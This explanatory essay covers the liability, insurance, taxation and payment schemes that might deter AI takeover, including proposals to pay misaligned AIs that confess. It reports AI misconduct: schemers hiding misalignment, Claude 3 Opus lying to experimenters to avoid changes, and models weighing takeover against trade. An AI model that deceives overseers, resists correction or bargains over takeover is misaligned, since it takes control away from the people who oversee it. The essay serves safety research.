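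Courts can sometimes disregard a company's separate legal status and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They do this rarely and unpredictably. It would be harder with an AI that had its own rights, because there might be nobody giving it instructions.

Companies can already evade liability by putting a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets, so refusing rights to AIs would not end the practice. But AI rights could make evasion much easier if the law treated the AI as the only responsible party.

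#### Keeping both parties liable

A rights regime doesn't require the law to do that. Employers are often liable for what their employees do at work, and both can be sued. Shavell lists this kind of extended liability among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem. It reduces risk to the extent that the additional party has money to lose and can control whoever causes the harm.

Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, offers a possible model. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI to start a profitable internet business, and the AI secretly sends fraudulent emails and steals people's identities. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer neglected. Under the bill, the victims would have to show only that the AI's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the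 AI intended or could have foreseen it. The developer would then pay. If the tort depends on a state of mind, the court would presume that the AI had the state of mind the court would infer in a human who acted the same way, unless the developer showed otherwise.

A legislature could apply the same rule to AIs that own property and let victims claim the full amount from either the AI or its developer. In the earlier case, the victims would collect $50 million from the AI and the remaining $1.95 billion from its developer. The developer would then expect to gain only if the AI's work was worth more to it than the damages it might have to pay.

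An AI with rights could refuse its developer's orders. The developer might then fairly argue that it should not pay for what the AI does, just as parents are not responsible for what their adult children do. But the developer chose how to train the AI and when to release it, and those decisions may matter more than anything the developer could do later. Similarly, the owner of an escaped tiger can't avoid liability just because he no longer controls it.

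Lawmakers could make a developer liable for as long as it receives a share of the AI's revenue, so that whoever receives the income also bears the cost of any harm. But the developer could then escape liability by giving up its share just before the danger peaked. Liability for a fixed period after release would be harder to evade, though if the AI knew the period, it might wait until the period ended to do its worst harm.

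Having two defendants makes little difference for the largest harms. If the AI had $500 billion and the developer had $1 trillion, their combined expected payment for a 1% chance of a $100 trillion loss would be $15 billion, compared with $10 billion from the developer alone.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make a developer pay for a large risk before anything goes wrong, but the developer would not buy enough cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. For the trillion-dollar developer, a fair premium for $100 trillion of cover would be $1 trillion, which is everything it owned, while going without insurance would cost it an expected $10 billion.

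If the law required full cover, the developer could go ahead only if the project was worth at least the expected harm. That would correct its decision about whether to run the AI. Shavell shows that the insured party also takes proper care if insurers can observe precautions and charge less for them. If they cannot, compulsory insurance makes the insured party more careless, since it no longer has its own money at stake. He mentions that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for this reason.

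An insurer can check whether a developer ran certain tests and who has access to its models, but checking whether a model is hiding misalignment is much harder. Insurance would therefore probably encourage developers to improve security more than to give their models good goals. The same problem would arise if AIs bought insurance for their own misconduct, because a fully insured AI would no longer lose its wealth when it harmed someone. The policy would have to leave a large part of every loss with the AI.

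Weil also values requiring insurance because it brings in a more cautious decision-maker. A developer that underrates the danger might ignore the threat of a lawsuit, but it could not release its system until an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the developer could afford, or investors put up enough money to cover the risk. This rule would favour rich developers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can keep parties with few assets from doing worthwhile things. Requiring every AI to hold a minimum amount of wealth before it could trade would have the same drawback, and would also encourage AIs to accumulate wealth.

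Insurers are judgment-proof too, because they can't pay out more than they have. A 1% chance of catastrophe costs an insurer with $50 billion of capital an expected $500 million, however large the catastrophe. It could therefore charge little more than $500 million for a policy that promised $100 trillion. Its expected payment for a takeover is zero, so competition between insurers would drive the price of takeover cover towards nothing.

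An insurance requirement would therefore do little about takeover risk by itself. It could help if combined with near-miss damages, which insurers would have to pay while the courts still worked. Insurers would then have a reason to study how likely a developer's systems were to fail dangerously and to set premiums accordingly.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggest the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model. That law required American nuclear power companies to buy insurance but limited their liability, which left the public to bear losses above the limit. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but not a very capable AI. A limit on liability would also leave the worst of the risk with people who had no share in the profits.

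### Taxes and a public share

Governments could tax the danger directly, as some tax carbon dioxide. Weil thinks this would be difficult, because each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a roughly known amount to the damage from climate change, but nobody knows how much a particular training run adds to the risk from AI. A tax on AI income is easier to collect, but a safe AI would owe as much as a dangerous one with the same earnings. It makes developers somewhat more cautious by reducing what they gain. If a tax halved the developer's gain of 10 in the earlier example, the developer would accept a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 10%, which is still far too high.

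A tax could also give the public some of the money. If AIs earned $1 trillion a year and paid a quarter of it in tax, the $250 billion would come to about $31 for each person in the world. At the earlier price of $10,000 for a 0.1% chance of death, $31 would compensate someone for a chance of about three in a million. The tax would divide the gains more fairly, but it would raise far too little to buy people's agreement to a serious risk. If one country with 4% of the world's people collected the whole tax, it could give each of its residents about $780 a year, while everyone else received nothing.

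A government could instead take a public share, such as a fifth of a developer's stock or a fifth of whatever an AI earned above some level. As a shareholder, it might get information that a tax collector would not. But it would also profit from the AI's growth, and officials who depended on the dividends might be slow to restrict the AI. The body that owned the share should therefore probably not also judge whether the AI was safe.

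#### When a tax defeats its purpose

Very high taxes on AIs would destroy the gains from trade that make it worthwhile to give them rights. Salib and Goldstein observe that a government could tax AI systems so heavily that their contract and property rights meant almost nothing. They expect governments to hold back, because few tax foreign companies or noncitizen immigrants at such rates, even though these groups have little or no say in elections.

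Their game shows how high taxes could go before an AI would do better by attacking than by trading. Suppose continued trade is worth 10,000 to the AI before tax, and a surprise attack is worth 5,000 whatever the tax. The last column gives the minimum probability the AI must assign to humans continuing to trade for trading to be its better option.

| Tax on the AI's gains from trade | Value of trade after tax | Trust the AI needs |
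|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | more than 17% |
| 20% | 8,000 | more than 25% |
| 40% | 6,000 | more than 50% |
| 50% | 5,000 | no level is enough |

If trade were worth 50,000, even an 80% tax would leave the AI with 10,000, so the safe rate depends on how valuable trade turns out to be. A low rate today also won't reassure an AI that thinks humans will raise the tax as soon as it becomes rich.

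A tax that is too low is also dangerous because AIs would accumulate wealth faster. One option is to tax wealth instead of income. In the earlier calculation, AIs that started with 0.1% of all wealth and grew it at 30% a year owned half of all wealth after about 32 years. A yearly tax of 10% on their wealth would cut that growth to 17%, and they would take about 64 years to reach half. An AI that spent its income promptly on its goals would pay much less than one that saved. But a wealth tax would also penalise harmless AIs that wanted to spend later, and AIs could avoid it by moving money to front companies or to countries without such a tax.

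Tax revenue might do more good if it were spent on prevention than on compensation. The $250 billion a year from the income tax could pay for monitoring AIs and for defences against them. The money would come from AIs' earnings instead of from ordinary taxpayers, though AIs' customers would bear part of the cost through higher prices. People in countries that received none of the revenue would still be safer if the defences worked.

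## Can an AI be paid in a way that does not fund a takeover?

Taxes and penalties apply to wealth that an AI already has, but whoever pays the AI can reduce the danger earlier by choosing the form of payment. If the AI is promised wealth in 50 years instead of cash now, it can't use the payment to rent computers today. But if it doubts the promise, it has little reason not to attack, and the public would suffer most from an attack.

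### Five forms of payment

| Form of payment | How far it could fund a takeover | Worth to the AI | Who bears the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free control of money now | A long way, if the sum is large | High for almost any goal | The public |
| Money for approved uses only | A little, if reviewers recognise dangerous purchases | High only if reviewers approve what it wants | The public if reviewers miss something, the AI if they refuse too much |
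| Spending on a harmless cause the AI chooses | Very little, if the cause really is harmless | High if it cares about such a cause, otherwise nothing | Mostly the AI, which may be unable to check that the money arrived |
| Assets in a trust | Very little until the trustees release them | High for a patient AI that trusts the trustees | The AI if the trustees fail it, the public if they release too much too soon |
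| A share of resources once humans are secure | Almost nothing beforehand | Possibly enormous, but only for a patient AI that believes the promise | The AI if people break the promise, the public if the AI never believed it |

Money that an AI can spend however it likes helps with almost any goal, so it is attractive to the AI and dangerous for everyone else. In *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, Tom Davidson (2023) would not give a misaligned AI free control of anything it could use for a takeover. If an AI admits to being misaligned, he would reward it with computing time on a secure system or spending on a cause it cares about. At the least, he would offer it an "easy retirement", in which its developer keeps running it slowly.

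Limiting the money to approved uses works best when the AI has no other income. An AI that already spends $1 million a year on mathematics could accept a $1 million grant for mathematics and spend its own money on something else. AIs own nothing under present law, so this problem would mainly arise if they were given the right to own property. Computing time is also hard to approve safely, because a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the AI is thinking about its values or planning an attack. The developer could run the AI on an isolated system and release none of its output, but that would satisfy only an AI that wanted the computing for its own sake.

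An AI could be paid with donations to a harmless cause, which would give it no resources. If it cared about animal welfare, it could value a donation to an animal charity highly, and the donation would bring it no computers or weapons. An AI with stranger goals might not want to support any acceptable cause. Reviewers would also have to reject causes that only looked harmless. A donation to a campaign for AI property rights, for instance, would buy political influence.

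Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees represent the interests of misaligned AIs. The developer donates money to the foundation and earmarks it for a particular AI. Once people can partly confirm that the AI has kept its side of the deal, the AI may spend part of the money on anything harmless. The trustees keep most of the money invested until society is stable and people have better tools to check whether the AI cooperated.

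The advantage for the AI is that it mainly has to trust the foundation, not the developer. However, the law does not provide for trustees who act for an AI, so a court might not hold them to their duties. The founders would have to choose trustees who cared about the job.

A trust fund can grow without becoming more dangerous. If the fund and the world economy both grow by 5% a year, $10 million becomes about $43 million after 30 years but is still the same share of all wealth. Redwood Research suggests that an AI might spend its money on computing power to work out its strategy, or on running copies of itself. Trustees would have to be much more careful about those purchases than about a donation to charity.

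Davidson's main proposal is to pay AIs only after researchers have solved alignment and people have become so rich that paying generously costs them little. Checking whether an AI had cooperated should also be easy by then. An AI cannot buy weapons with such a promise unless it can sell the promise or borrow against it. If lenders charged 10% interest and expected people to pay, an AI owed $1 billion in 30 years could borrow about $57 million today. The agreement should therefore bar the AI from transferring its claim.

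### Why an early AI might settle for little

A weak AI should demand less than a strong one because it gives up less by cooperating. Redwood Research describes early schemers as having at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect stronger models to replace it soon, so without a deal, it will get much of what it wants only if a later model takes over and then serves its goals. If the chance of a takeover is 20% and the chance that the winner would serve those goals is 5%, the early AI has only a 1% chance of benefiting.

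Davidson works out when cooperation is in an AI's interest. Let *T* be what a takeover is worth to the AI and *C* what the compensation is worth. Let *p* be the chance that humans stay in control even if the AI works against them, and *q* the extra chance that they lose control because it does. The AI does better by cooperating if

*C* × *p* > (*T* − *C*) × *q*

Equivalently, *C* must be greater than *T* × *q*/(*p* + *q*). If *p* is 60% and *q* is 2%, the compensation has to be worth only about 3% as much as a takeover. With the same *p* and a *q* of 30%, it has to be worth a third as much.

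The price falls further if the AI expects little from a takeover by its successors. Davidson therefore suggests varying how each generation is trained so that a misaligned AI is unlikely to share the next one's goals. This would help the public even if nobody offered the AI a deal, because an AI has less reason to help a successor whose goals it does not share.

Developers cannot get honest confessions of misalignment just by rewarding AIs for them during training, because this would also teach aligned models to claim they were misaligned. A payment avoids this problem if it appeals to a misaligned AI's own goals without training the AI to give a particular answer.

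Payments could also encourage scheming. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* considers an offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. An AI might scheme so that it can sell the evidence later. A developer could reduce this risk by paying only for scheming that predates the offer, but it might struggle to establish the dates.

### Can the AI trust the promise?

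Delayed or restricted payment is safer for the public but harder for the AI to trust. A developer controls nearly everything its model sees and could fake the offer, the contract and the bank statement. According to Transformer, researchers often place models in simulations without telling them, partly to see whether they will misbehave. An AI that knows this has good reason to suspect that an offer of amnesty is another test.

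Starting to negotiate is also riskier for the AI than for the developer. Redwood Research points out that people may learn something private from the negotiation, while the AI forgets it by default. An AI that admits to being misaligned in order to hear the offer has already given away much of what it had to sell. The developer should therefore promise to pay for the admission even if the talks fail.

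Genuine payments are not always secure either. Someone could give an AI the login details for a real account and later change the password, switch the AI off or delete its weights. If the payment is not due for decades, the developer may have closed or lost control of its assets by then. A government might also decide that the developer had no right to make the promise.

Delay matters less to a patient AI. Suppose an AI can choose between $1 million now, which it is 95% sure of receiving, and $10 million in 20 years, which it thinks has a 20% chance of arriving. If it cares only about the average payment and does not mind waiting, the immediate payment is worth $950,000 to it and the later one $2 million. If it discounts the future at 10% a year, the later payment is worth only about $300,000.

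Late payment may therefore appeal most to AIs with long-term goals, which are also the most likely to plan a takeover years ahead. Davidson would offer both kinds of payment because the developer may not know which kind of AI it has.

#### Making promises more believable

The simplest way for people to gain AIs' trust is to keep their promises. A developer could start with small deals that pay out at once and publish the results where later models will learn about them. Small offers are also easier to believe. If faking convincing emails, contracts and recordings would cost more than paying $400, a capable AI can infer that a $400 offer is probably real.

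Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that developers adopt formal honesty policies. Transformer describes a policy in which a developer attaches an "honest" tag to real situations, including real offers, and never to tests. The developer would also compensate AIs that it deceived during safety tests.

A company that stopped lying to its models would have to give up some of the tests that protect the public, because many tests work only if the AI thinks a false situation is real. A model that could recognise every fake could behave well in every test and badly the rest of the time. Using the tag only for offers would preserve most tests, but a thief or careless employee who obtained the tag could make it useless.

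#### Matching the payment to the work

People also need a reason to trust the AI. If an AI shows them a hidden flaw in its developer's security, they can check it and pay immediately. It may take years to find out whether its safety research was sound, and a promise never to attempt a takeover is even harder to verify. Delaying payment gives people time to check, and an AI that is still waiting to be paid could lose that payment if humans lose control.

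An AI that has already been paid in full has no financial reason to keep cooperating. A developer could therefore pay part of the price immediately and leave the rest with trustees. The first payment would show the AI that the offer was real, and the second would give it a reason to behave well afterwards. This would work only if the trustees cancelled the second payment when the AI broke the agreement, but never merely because they disliked what the AI wanted.

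### How much would humans have to offer?

How much humans would have to offer an AI also depends on its attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, considers a misaligned AI with a 50% chance of taking over. If the AI is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average amount of resources it gets, an attempt is worth half of everything to it, so humans would have to offer it more than half to prevent one. An AI that received so much might soon be able to take the rest.

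A risk-averse AI prefers a smaller guaranteed gain to a gamble with a higher average payoff. Suppose an AI values a share *x* of all resources at √*x*. Everything is then worth 1 to it, so a 50% chance of everything is worth 0.5. A guaranteed quarter is also worth 0.5, because √0.25 = 0.5, so the AI will take any guaranteed share above a quarter over the gamble. If it values *x* at *x*^0.1 instead, it will take any guaranteed share above 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

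These figures assume that the AI is sure of being paid. If it thinks the probability of payment is *t*, and gets nothing otherwise, the offer must exceed 0.5/*t* for the risk-neutral AI, (0.5/*t*)² for the square-root AI and (0.5/*t*)¹⁰ for the tenth-root AI.

| Chance of payment, as the AI sees it | Risk-neutral AI | Square-root AI | Tenth-root AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 56% | 31% | 0.3% |
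| 75% | 67% | 44% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 83% | 69% | 16% |
| 50% or less | No offer is enough | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

Doubt about whether the AI will be paid raises the price of a deal most for the most risk-averse AI. If the chance of payment falls from 100% to 60%, the AI with tenth-root utility demands about 165 times as much. Risk aversion can therefore make a deal cheap only if the AI mostly believes it will be paid.

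#### Ten cents a day

Even 0.1% of everything might be far more than a developer could pay. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends a stronger kind of risk aversion, under which an AI with wealth *w* has utility

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αw*)

where a larger *α* means greater risk aversion. Utility can never exceed 1, so once an AI is moderately rich, further wealth is worth almost nothing to it. If *α* is 0.01 and wealth is in dollars, an AI that sees a 50% chance of a successful takeover and a 51% chance of being paid will cooperate for about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is equivalent to roughly 10 cents a day.

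A much less risk-averse AI could also be affordable. If *α* is 0.000001, the same calculation gives $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which a developer could afford if the AI's work was worth more than that. Such an AI would seem almost risk-neutral about ordinary sums, since it would be nearly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001.

This kind of utility also keeps the AI from becoming more willing to gamble as it grows richer, which matters if AIs are to accumulate wealth. The square-root AI would take $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100 if it had no savings, but it would take the gamble if it had $10,000 in the bank. An AI with *α* at 0.01 would take the $40 in both cases.

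An AI can also be too risk-averse. With *α* at 0.01, an AI would choose a 51% chance of earning $394 honestly over a 99% chance of stealing $10. With *α* at 0.1, it would choose the theft. The more risk-averse AI would be less likely to attempt a takeover but more likely to commit small, safe crimes.

#### Where the calculation could fail

No payment would deter an AI that thought it was more likely to succeed at a takeover than to be paid. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts this and aims the proposal at AIs that still see a significant chance of failure. Developers could misjudge how likely an AI thinks failure is, because an AI that secretly expected to win could accept its daily payment until it was ready to take over. The public would then suffer the consequences of the developers' mistake.

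The payments could also add up to a large sum if many copies of an AI receive them. Developers may not know whether one copy cares about money that goes to another, so *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying every copy. It also says developers could pay tens, hundreds or thousands of times the minimum, to allow for error. If a million copies each received 100 times the minimum, the total would be $10 million a day, or about $3.7 billion a year. Copies that cooperated could pool that money, so a limit on pooling might matter as much as the size of each payment.

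*Risk-Averse AIs* argues that such AIs would already be running companies and advising leaders, so modest wages would add little to their power. It compares paying them to a dictator giving expensive wine to generals who already command troops. The comparison is persuasive for AIs in powerful positions, but it assumes that people have already accepted most of the danger. The AIs would also avoid risky investments, so their savings would grow more slowly.

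An AI that is cheap for its developer to satisfy may also be cheap for others to bribe. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that the AI would trust its developer more than a stranger, and would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. But by the same reasoning, a hostile government with a better record of paying could outbid the developer with a few hundred dollars.

#### Can developers train AIs to be risk-averse?

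Developers could offer an AI a choice between gambles with real prizes, then reward it for choosing as a risk-averse agent would. Calculating which gamble the AI should choose is easier than judging a long piece of research. A misaligned AI could still learn to give the right answers in training without becoming risk-averse about a takeover.

Early evidence is encouraging but limited. *Risk-Averse AIs* cites a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, in which GPT-4o made risk-averse choices and described itself as risk-averse after training on only 32 examples. In a 2026 experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that risk aversion learned with small stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous ones. The models in these experiments were not choosing whether to attempt a real takeover, and no one can safely test that.

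Training an AI to be risk-averse might have harmful side effects even if it worked. Such an AI would care a great deal about avoiding the worst outcomes, so if its only goal was human welfare, it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people because of a tiny chance of a terrible future. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers the possibility that an AI would drive humanity extinct to prevent a fate it judged to be worse. The paper therefore recommends combining risk aversion with obedience to rules and instructions, rather than with a goal of maximising welfare.

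### What happened when researchers offered a model a deal?

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic published a test of whether a deal would make Claude 3 Opus more honest. The model sometimes lied to experimenters to avoid changes it objected to. The researchers let it object openly to tasks it did not want to do. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice.

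Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and that the researchers actually donated $4,000. But offering money made no more difference than offering a chance to object directly to Fish, who led Anthropic's work on model welfare. The test is therefore stronger evidence that a model may use an honest way to object than that it will reveal its misalignment for money.

The result also may not apply to a more capable schemer. Claude 3 Opus could not take over, so it had no chance of a takeover to give up. An AI that suspected a trap might refuse a genuine offer or accept it dishonestly. Newer models might be more likely to suspect that the offer was a test, so the same experiment could give a different result with them.

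There is little direct evidence about what would motivate other models. Transformer mentions anecdotes in which Claude, given free use of computing time, drew fractals. When the reporter asked Claude Opus 4.8 what it would want from a deal, it said it cared more about human credibility than about tangible rewards, but added that it could not tell whether this was a real preference. Asking a model is easy, but a misaligned AI could lie, and an aligned one might say whatever sounded thoughtful.

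A better test would vary the payment and its credibility separately. Researchers could offer different copies of a model $10, $1,000 or nothing for finding the same hidden flaw, and pay some immediately and others a month later. If the copies offered money found the flaw more often, the payment probably made a difference. Researchers would have to keep every promise, because breaking one could make later models less likely to accept deals.

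Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, told Transformer that a deal can work even if the AI has no inner experiences, as long as its behaviour responds to what people offer. She advises developers not to train their models to refuse deals from trusted people, since this could permanently reduce the chance of making deals later.

Even a model that understands the offer may do badly by accepting it. Salib told Transformer that an AI that reveals its misalignment invites its developer to modify it or keep it out of use, so it loses the chance to do work it values. The payment would have to be worth more to the AI than that work, so a promise to store its weights and run it again later might be worth more to it than cash.

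### Duties attached to AI property

Under a rights regime, AIs would have free control of money, the most dangerous of the five forms of payment. Salib and Goldstein would restrain AIs with duties. The law could recognize an AI's contracts, property and tort claims only if the AI does not use its wealth to become more able to harm humans. The limits they propose on self-improvement, weapons and political influence would support this condition, as would the reporting duties they propose.

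A deal can limit an AI to spending its pay on a list of approved uses, while legal duties like these usually forbid particular purchases and permit everything else. The duties leave AIs free to make many more useful trades, which Salib and Goldstein's argument for peace requires, but an AI could buy something dangerous that lawmakers had not thought of. A general ban on an AI increasing its power would cover more cases, but almost any profitable investment might break it.

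Salib and Goldstein support these duties by denying AIs rights to self-improvement, reproduction and comprehensive privacy. If people expected AIs to make themselves much stronger than humans, AIs would have less reason to trust people to respect their other rights. Many cooperating copies of an AI might be able to get what they wanted without keeping the peace, and privacy would let AIs develop new abilities in secret.

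Salib and Goldstein base these conclusions only on human safety. They accept that AI welfare may eventually matter morally, but argue that withholding a right might not wrong an AI as it would a person. For example, an AI that does not care about privacy for its own sake may lose little without it.

Their position on privacy is hard to reconcile with some proposals for deals. Redwood Research suggests developers could gain an AI's trust by guaranteeing that its thoughts will stay private while it negotiates. The law could allow this for a short conversation with a weak AI and still require a wealthy AI to disclose what it buys and how capable it is. But people would have to give up some evidence of misalignment to make the deal possible.

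AIs' lack of political rights creates another problem of trust, because an AI that cannot vote has to rely on people continuing to profit from trade with it. Trade protects a productive AI better than one living on its savings. But Salib and Goldstein note that AIs could use political rights to claim a larger share of public spending at people's expense.

A developer making a deal can refuse to hand over the dangerous asset, which is simpler than enforcing duties.

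### Whose resources is the developer promising?

A developer can pay an AI 10 cents a day or donate $4,000 from its own funds, but it can't fund a promised share of the future that way, because most of the future's resources will belong to other people.

Suppose a developer expects to control 2% of all wealth one day and promises an AI 10% of all wealth. Even if the developer gave up everything it had, it could supply only a fifth of the payment. Other people would have to supply the rest, which is 8% of all wealth. They did not sign the agreement, and many of them may not have been born when the developer made it.

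Those people might still benefit. Suppose the chance of takeover is 10%, and a takeover would leave humans with nothing. Giving up 1% of all future resources would then increase what humans could expect to keep if it cut the risk by more than about 0.9 percentage points. Davidson adds that most people would gain little from extra wealth once they were extremely rich, so they could pay an AI generously without much sacrifice. But someone would need the authority to make such a bargain, and a technology company cannot tax the world's population.

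The AI has the same reason as the public to worry about whether the developer has the authority to make this offer. If a risk-neutral AI sees only a 30% chance that other people will honour the developer's promise of 10% of everything, the promise is worth at most 3% of everything to it. A larger offer might be even less credible, because it would require more people to give up more.

Davidson expects people to keep such promises because it would be right to reward AIs that helped them, and because many of the people who made the promises may still be alive. But he warns that a group that seized power might refuse. Governments could strengthen the promises by publicly approving them, but a single government could commit only its own country's resources, and a later government might reverse the decision.

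Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by promising only what they own. A company might put some of its shares in a trust for AIs that help prevent a takeover. Its shareholders, who also profit from its AIs, would bear the cost. The trust would need to hold non-voting shares, because votes could let an AI influence how the company trains later models.

A payment that does not fund a takeover might be too small to satisfy a powerful risk-neutral AI. If an AI demanded half of everything, no developer could honestly accept its terms, and people outside the company would have to decide whether to pay, fight or look for another way to control it.
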